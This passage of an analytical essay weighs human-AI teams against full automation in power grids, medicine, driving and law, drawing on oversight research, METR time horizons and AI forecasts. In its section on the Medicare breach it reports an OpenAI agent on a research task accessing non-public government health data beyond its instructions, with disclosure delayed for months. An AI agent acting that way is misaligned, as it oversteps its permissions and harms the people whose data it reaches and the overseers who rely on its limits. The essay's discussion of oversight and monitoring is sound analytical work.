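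The guidance is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it cites no experiment that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together in the same emergency. No published study appears to have made that comparison for a real blackout, and simulations and single-site reports can't show which arrangement would work best in one.

How much a person could contribute would depend partly on how much time they had. In the 2026 grid contest, a slightly overloaded line stayed connected for about 15 minutes. The controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, so an operator would have several minutes to check its proposal. If a line carried more than twice its limit, protective equipment disconnected it before anyone could act, as already happens on real grids.

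*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) warns that tiny changes in the input can mislead AI models trained on data, and that real grids often have missing or wrong readings. An operator who phones a crew beside a damaged substation may learn something that no sensor has reported, but an operator who depends on the same faulty readings as the AI may make the same mistake.

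Researchers could run a better test on the simulated grid. Experienced operators would take over a few hours before the failures that defeated the contest agents, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent's advice. The researchers could compare both arrangements with the agent alone, and add faults that the agent's own simulations leave out.

### Planning and inspection

Planning gives people more time to improve on the software's proposals or reject them. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) tests a method in which software selects a few useful grid layouts in advance, so that engineers can check their safety before operators use them. In most cases, adding a single alternative layout cut generation costs by 0.046% to 0.135%. Choosing the best layout afresh at every step saved only slightly more, so limiting the software to a few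 layouts that engineers could check sacrificed very little of the possible savings. Choosing afresh also took more than two days of computing per case and would have required operators to change the grid constantly, which the paper describes as impractical.

People also decide what counts as a good plan, and their standards differ. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) tests a switching program on data from two European grid operators. One operator required that a new layout not worsen the effects of a connection point failing inside a substation, while the other had no such requirement at the time. The program can search for layouts that meet either standard, but the operators have to decide which risks to accept.

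AI agents may also take over much of the routine work of planning. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes using them to run the repeated simulations for grid studies and to help train new operators when experienced colleagues have little time to teach. Air traffic planners can review recommendations for balancing the number of flights up to a week ahead. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that American regulators have started an $875 million effort to manage airspace more efficiently with AI, though critics say it won't solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. None of this work compares plans made by people, by AI and by both together.

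The comparison would be much easier to make in inspections of bridges, pipes and rails, but good three-way studies are hard to find there too. Inspectors could look for cracks in a set of sewer photographs, first without software and later with it, while the software also judged the photographs alone. Engineers could then dig up a sample of the pipes to check which judgments were right. The sample would have to include some pipes that were judged sound every time, because otherwise the study would miss cracks that both the inspectors and the software had overlooked.

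## Reasons for human involvement that accuracy scores leave out

Even if AI alone scored highest in every missing comparison on patients, streets and power grids, a hospital or city might still want people involved. Someone has to choose the AI's goals and answer for the harm it does. The people affected may be entitled to have a human decide. An independent human check may also prevent rare disasters that barely change an average score.

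These reasons call for different amounts of human involvement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. A person only over the loop is not part of a human-machine team in the sense used here, so full automation is compatible with any reason that needs people only at that level.

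### Choosing between goals

Better predictions can't determine whether a longer life is worth more discomfort, or how much delay people should accept for a safer road. A patient has to take part in decisions whose consequences fall mainly on her, while people usually set the rules in advance for decisions that affect everyone who uses a road.

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles, with the aim that these vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers can't authorise any of them until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

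The government published a draft in June 2026. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes three possible standards from an earlier legal review: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to that review wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The government proposes the first standard because it expects a stricter one to delay the vehicles and their potential safety benefits.

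Crash data could help estimate how many more people would die if driverless vehicles were delayed, but it can't determine how much risk the public should accept from a new technology. People have to decide that, and they can do so once for all vehicles, without putting a driver in each one.

A crash rate also omits some goals. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) warns that driverless taxis could delay buses and add pollution outside schools. The vehicles on trial are not wheelchair accessible, and under current proposals no driver would be there to help older or disabled passengers get in. Those passengers may need a person on every trip to help them board, even if the software's driving needs no correction.

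Rules written in advance will sometimes miss a conflict nobody foresaw. If the system recognises the conflict and there is time to ask, a person then has to decide during the case. This part of the original argument still holds, and it applies most to open-ended problems, where unforeseen conflicts are most likely. It supports delegation, which means referring those cases to a person, but it doesn't support having a person approve every case.

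### Answering for harm

When a doctor makes a bad decision, the patient can demand an explanation, sue, or complain to a regulator, but nobody can usefully punish software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires a link from the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. That person need not have been present, so a manager who approved the software may meet the condition better than an operator who had two seconds to react.

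The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility for driving from the user to a company. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how the car drives, but may have to take over when prompted. If a vehicle travels without such a person, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold or falsify certain safety information, and senior managers can be liable.

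British law therefore separates accountability from having a human in the loop. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The rules must also aim to ensure that the car keeps driving safely while it waits for someone to take over, and that it deals safely with the situation if nobody does. These requirements are sensible, because some people in the driving simulator took more than 20 seconds to take over.

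Keeping a person involved in each case can even make accountability worse. Safety investigators faulted both Uber and the operator for the fatal self-driving crash in Tempe. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that oversight rules let vendors and government agencies avoid accountability by shifting it onto frontline staff, who have little control over the system.

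Company liability has weaknesses too. A victim may struggle to prove what the software did, especially if the company holds the records, and a large company may treat fines as a cost of business. Independent investigators and a requirement that companies share data address these problems more directly than a human driver would.

### The claim to a human decision

Someone refused parole or a disability benefit may want a person to hear their case, even if software would make fewer mistakes. That wish is about who decides, so a better decision can't fully satisfy it. Similarly, a dying patient's family may want to talk to a doctor, even though an AI can write a letter that readers find as kind as a doctor's.

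There are two different reasons for the claim. One is that justice requires attention to the individual, which the computer scientist Reuben Binns argues depends on human judgment. This has the same problem as Allport's point about delinquents, because people who depart from a group's rate when making a prediction are usually less accurate than the rate itself. Software that reads a whole file may also take account of more individual circumstances than an official with ten minutes. The other reason is respect. A person can listen, explain and be moved by an appeal for mercy, and some people think a decision to imprison someone is legitimate only if another person makes it. That view can't be refuted with accuracy scores. But the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that there is a good case for a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

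Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

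Giving applicants the right to ask for human review requires far fewer staff than having a person approve every decision. If software refuses 1,000 applications and 50 applicants ask a person to reconsider, officials hear only those 50 cases, so the applicants in effect choose which cases go to a person. But those who most need a hearing may not know they can ask for one, so an agency might have to offer it to everyone whom a refusal would seriously harm.

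This is the strongest of the four arguments for involving a person in individual cases, but it covers only some of the decisions in the original argument. It has force when a doctor tells a family that treatment has failed, much less when a radiologist the patient will never meet reads a scan, and almost none when a car brakes or a grid operator switches a line. It also doesn't show that the person should work with an AI, since someone could hear an appeal without one. An official who approves every recommendation without reading the file doesn't satisfy the claim.

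### Catching rare, severe failures

Imagine an AI that fails disastrously once in 10,000 cases, doing $1 million of harm each time. Preventing every such failure would raise its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, too little for most trials to detect, but would save an average of $100 per case. Having a person review every case is worthwhile if

p × c × H > k

Human review is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds its full cost, including delay and any harm from mistaken overrides. The expected harm prevented per case is the rate of severe failures, times the share of them the reviewer catches, times the harm from each. Suppose severe failures cause an average of $100 of harm per case and each review costs $20. A reviewer who catches half the failures prevents $50 of harm per case, which justifies the cost. One who catches a tenth prevents $10, so the reviews cost more than they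 save.

The argument therefore depends on c, which is hard to measure because a reviewer may see only one real failure in 10,000 cases. An employer could estimate c by planting faults among the cases, much as airports test screeners by adding fake weapon images to luggage scans.

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide it. The evidence he reviews suggests that they often can't. People accept bad advice, as some doctors did in the automation bias trial, and they also override good advice. Their corrections can introduce new unfairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which showing people an algorithm's risk score for defendants awaiting trial widened the racial disparity in their decisions in some conditions.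 Green also objects that an ineffective overseer makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. He told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

Newer evidence from people overseeing AI agents supports his first objection. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants actively checked the agents' work by running tests and inspecting output. But they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. An overseer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the oversight worked, since participants were about equally confident across tasks even though how often they found defects varied substantially.

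*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. Real overseers may know their jobs better than experimental participants, but they may also be busier. Some people clearly do catch errors, as the endoscopists in the colorectal study did. This shows that oversight can work, but it doesn't justify the policies, because a government that relies on oversight should have to show that it works in the job at hand.

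The checker doesn't have to be a person either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models that checked whether other AI systems' work complied with rules. Seeing a detailed account of how the work was done led some checkers to confidently reject correct work, rather than making them gullible as had been feared. Adding a single label removed part of the problem. An overly suspicious checker may be better than an overly trusting one where failures are catastrophic, but a hospital or control room can't function if it constantly stops for false alarms. AI checkers need the same testing as human ones, and they may share blind spots with the system they check.

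### The Medicare breach

Several 2026 incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions strengthen the case for independent checks. In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed public and non-public data on an Australian Medicare portal, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes delays inside the Australian government as well. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

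A score for the quality of the agent's research could have missed the breach, because an agent can do its task well while using data it has no right to see. The breach therefore supports the claim that averages hide important failures. It is weaker evidence for having a person approve every step, because an agent may take thousands of steps and a tired reviewer might approve one more request to a government website. Restricting which systems an agent can reach, raising an automatic alarm when it tries to go further, and giving someone the power to shut it down would address the same risk. The slow disclosure was a separate failure, which calls for a duty to report incidents quickly.

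Green proposes a similar shift, from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, commits to monitoring medical AI devices throughout their working lives instead of relying too heavily on a single assessment. Monitoring could reveal a gradual decline in accuracy that no individual doctor would notice, but it can't protect the first patient harmed by a new fault. A human check in every case can still be worthwhile if a failure would be irreversible and a competent person has time to prevent it.

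### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it.

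For most systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each output, so it is less demanding than CISA's guidance on industrial equipment. Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule: at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

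It is much easier to check that a system has a stop button than to establish that someone will know when to press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Green's evidence is a strong reason to prefer the experiments, at least where a failure could kill someone.

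Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review explains. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

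## Whether an advantage for teams can last

A team that is the best way to do a job today could become a poor way to do it within five years, so the fourth premise needs a reason why people's contributions would still be worth having as AI improves.

### How long teams have stayed ahead

The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated that human-machine teams were useful for "barely a decade" in chess and "a year at best" in Go, after which the person became a liability. Avturchin (2018) copied these remarks from Reddit in *Gwern about centaurs*, under a headline that gives teams in any field no more than ten years. The headline is avturchin's wording and goes well beyond Gwern's remark.

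The dates given for when teams lost their advantage in chess and Go are guesses. *Nothing to Check*, an essay in a venture-capital newsletter, says the advantage in chess lasted about twenty years. Teams were still winning when the freestyle series ended in 2008, and good evidence of when they stopped beating the best engine is hard to find. Go never had a major tournament for teams, so Gwern inferred when their advantage ended from how far the programs had pulled ahead of people by 2017. Yet a person who knew the ring trick could still have corrected KataGo years later.

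A commenter objected that games with fixed options and full information are a poor guide to the rest of human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had generalised from the same games when the result favoured teams. That is a fair complaint about Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection, because we can't infer from two board games how long teams will last in hospitals.

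Before Jan Kulveit co-wrote the call to test AI in teams with people, he and co-authors described three stages that each field may go through at its own pace. At first people outperform AI, then teams outperform both, and finally AI outperforms people and gains nothing from working with them. Some fields may skip the team stage, and others may never leave it.

One way to tell the periods apart is by how someone with $1,000 to spend on a project should divide it between people and AI. In the last period, they should spend it all on AI, even if a person would do no harm. For example, a correspondence chess player who copies every engine move does as well as the engine, but paying the player doesn't improve the play.

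Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* in February 2026 that "We're already in our centaur phase for software" and that it "may be very brief". Anthropic sells coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in making these claims, but he also sees internal data that outsiders don't.

*Nothing to Check* proposes that periods of human-machine teamwork last longer where people can explain their reasoning and check the machine's. It says chess and driving had long periods of teamwork, while Go and protein-structure prediction had almost none because the skill was intuitive. The essay fits this pattern to four cases after the fact, and driving fits badly. People still supervise tens of millions of partly automated cars, but that doesn't show that supervised cars are safer than driverless ones. Software can often check the same work that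 people can, and Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in fields where software can check the work. Ease of checking could therefore shorten a period of teamwork as well as lengthen it.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

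P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that h measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

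In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore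 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and today's best models are already well past 30 minutes.

A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can take over any job made up of shorter tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people who set the times knew little about each project, like a new contractor. An employee who knows the project may be much faster. Horizons also vary widely between fields. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes.

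AI also seems less capable on real work inside AI companies than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate. Those extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models on real tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Impossible tasks may explain part of that gap, since an agent can't reach 80% if nobody could complete a quarter of its tasks. The gap seems smaller at lower success rates. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon perhaps a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours.

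Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, any advantage for teams should last longer than the benchmark trend suggests, but the horizon is still growing.

The same is true of reliability. A 50% success rate is no use to a hospital, and METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more. If β is 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks that take a person about 33 minutes, so people would still have plenty of work. But if the curve kept its shape and the horizon went on doubling every 3.6 months, the agent would reach 98% on 27-hour tasks about 20 months later. METR can't yet measure such high reliability, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that strict standards can delay full automation for a year or two without ruling it out.

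### Why people might keep contributing

Proponents of teams can reply that work expands, and that as software takes over a task, people move on to choosing goals, checking results and dealing with other people. OpenAI describes a similar shift among its own researchers. It announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even that system is supposed to work under human supervision, and people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy OpenAI's models.

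The remaining human work can also get harder. METR points out that an AI needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes longer. If ten six-minute interventions become five fifteen-minute ones, the person's total work rises from 60 minutes to 75.

But much of this new work lies outside individual cases. A researcher who sets priorities for a hundred agents and then leaves them alone has fully automated a hundred projects, in the sense used here. Someone who checks each result is still part of a team, but checking becomes harder for people as errors become rarer and less obvious. Relationships are a more durable reason to involve a person, but they are not evidence that the person improves the AI's decisions.

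People also know things that the AI doesn't, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Better records can remove this advantage, even though better reasoning can't, so the advantage will probably last longest where facts are hard to record or where people will confide only in another person.

Permission is a separate case. A patient's consent to surgery remains necessary because the decision is hers. A hospital may also require a doctor to sign the order, but this improves the result only if the doctor sometimes correctly refuses.

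Human-machine teams can stay common for decades because institutions change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Hospitals, for example, have to rewrite contracts, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they change who reads a scan. This delay doesn't mean that teams have an advantage, because a hospital can keep a worse arrangement for years.

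The best argument for lasting synergy is that people and AI may go on making different mistakes. METR reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A team that could recognise the tasks the agent always fails and give them to a person would easily beat the agent.

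Rapid progress makes it harder for people to know when to override the AI. What they have learned about one model's weaknesses may be wrong about its successor, which can arrive within months. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so people have to be even more selective about overriding them. People may still catch an occasional disaster, but other AI systems with different weaknesses will be candidates for that job too.

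### When a small advantage isn't worth paying for

A team can remain slightly more accurate than AI alone and still be the worse choice because of the cost of human time. Suppose an AI gets 990 of 1,000 cases right and a team gets 992, with a person spending three minutes on each case. The two extra right answers take 50 hours of work, so at $60 an hour each one costs $1,500. Paying that much is easily justified to avoid missing a cancer, but not to avoid misdirecting a parcel.

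The same money might also buy a second opinion from another AI, or more computing time for the first. The fair comparison is therefore between a team and the best automated system the team's whole budget could pay for.

AI isn't always cheaper than the people it works with. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At that price, an hour of an expert's time is well worth paying for if it stops the agents from pursuing a bad idea. Keeping people involved will save money on some large, unusual projects for as long as computing on that scale remains expensive. Full automation will more often be cheaper for short, frequent tasks, where waiting for a person can take longer than the task itself. In driving or running a power grid, the delay can also make the result worse.

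### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to think that people could keep working even if AI were better at everything. Whoever gives up less of other work to do a task has a comparative advantage in it.

Suppose a clinic can run an AI for ten hours a day. In an hour, the AI can read 60 scans or write 30 letters to patients, and a clerk can read 3 scans or write 3 letters. Both do equally good work. The AI is faster at both tasks, but it could read two scans in the time it takes to write a letter, while the clerk could read only one. The clinic needs 60 letters a day and as many scans as possible.

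| | Letters by AI | Letters by clerk | Scans by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60 | 0 | 480 |
| AI and clerk, who works eight hours | 36 | 24 | 528 |

By writing letters, the clerk frees 48 minutes of the AI's time, enough for 48 more scans. If the clerk read scans instead, the clinic would gain only 24. So the clinic does more with the clerk than without, even though the clerk is much slower than the AI at everything.

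Yet no scan or letter is any better, and nobody has corrected the AI. The clinic gains only because the AI's hours are limited. It could read the same number of scans by running the AI for another 48 minutes, so the clerk's whole day is worth no more than those 48 minutes cost, which is $4 if the AI costs $5 an hour. Comparative advantage can therefore explain why someone would still have useful work to do, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage or give any reason to expect synergy on an individual case.

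### Whether AI use erodes human skill

A team's advantage could also shrink because the person gets worse at the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI that points out possible polyps during colonoscopy. It compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

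The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying. But the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which might be easier to reverse. The finding needs to be replicated in a stronger study before it is treated as a general law. Such a study would switch the AI off on randomly chosen days over several years and compare its users with similar doctors who never had it.

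If this loss of skill is real, it undermines the claim that teams will stay ahead. A doctor who relies on the AI to find polyps will notice fewer of those it misses, so the team's results will move towards the AI's. Patients might still be better off than before doctors used the AI, as long as it keeps working. The loss of skill becomes dangerous when the software fails, or when a hospital counts on the doctor as an independent check.

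Regular practice without AI, which the CISA guidance recommends for industrial operators, could preserve the skill. But if the AI finds more adenomas than an unaided doctor, patients examined on practice days get worse care. Practicing on simulators and old recordings would avoid this, if the skills carry over to real patients. Trainees pose a harder problem, since someone who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill.

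### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will overtake experts, partly because they are forecasting different things. The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they argue for one. A panel of experts and superforecasters polled in April and May gave much later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

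| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century |

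The panel's wording covers every such occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay its milestone for years. The panel also answered before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's views was available. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

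The AI Futures Project's record is a reason for some caution about forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later they sharply shortened their timelines, after an acceleration that their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. They had not worked out why the model was wrong.

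Others have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that guess was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

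None of these milestones directly concerns teams. A company might prefer AI researchers alone to human researchers alone, and still do best with both working together. Even an AI that beat top experts at virtually everything could have blind spots that an expert recognised. But if AI reached the milestones, it would be stronger in most fields than the people advising or checking it, which is the situation where teams have done worst.

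### Observations that would favour each side

The clearest test would repeat the same three-way comparison with each new generation of AI, using similar cases and people with similar training. If the AI's score without a human partner kept rising and the team kept the same lead, that would be good evidence for the fourth premise, especially if a second AI with the same budget couldn't match the person's contribution. If the lead shrank with each generation, as the professionals' lead over bots has in forecasting contests, and then reversed, the premise would fail in that field.

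Records that companies and hospitals already keep could help show whether the human role will last. Waymo could publish how often its cars send requests for help to remote assistants. If that rate were tracked over several versions of the software on the same kinds of road, a level rate would suggest a lasting human role, while a fall towards zero without more blocked streets or crashes would suggest a temporary one. Screening programmes could similarly track how often radiologists overrule each new version of the AI, both correctly and wrongly.

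The number of people still employed is much weaker evidence. A hospital might have as many radiologists in 2040 as it has now because the law requires them, patients want them, or there are far more scans to read. To find out whether they still improved the readings, someone would have to compare their results with the AI's on the same scans.
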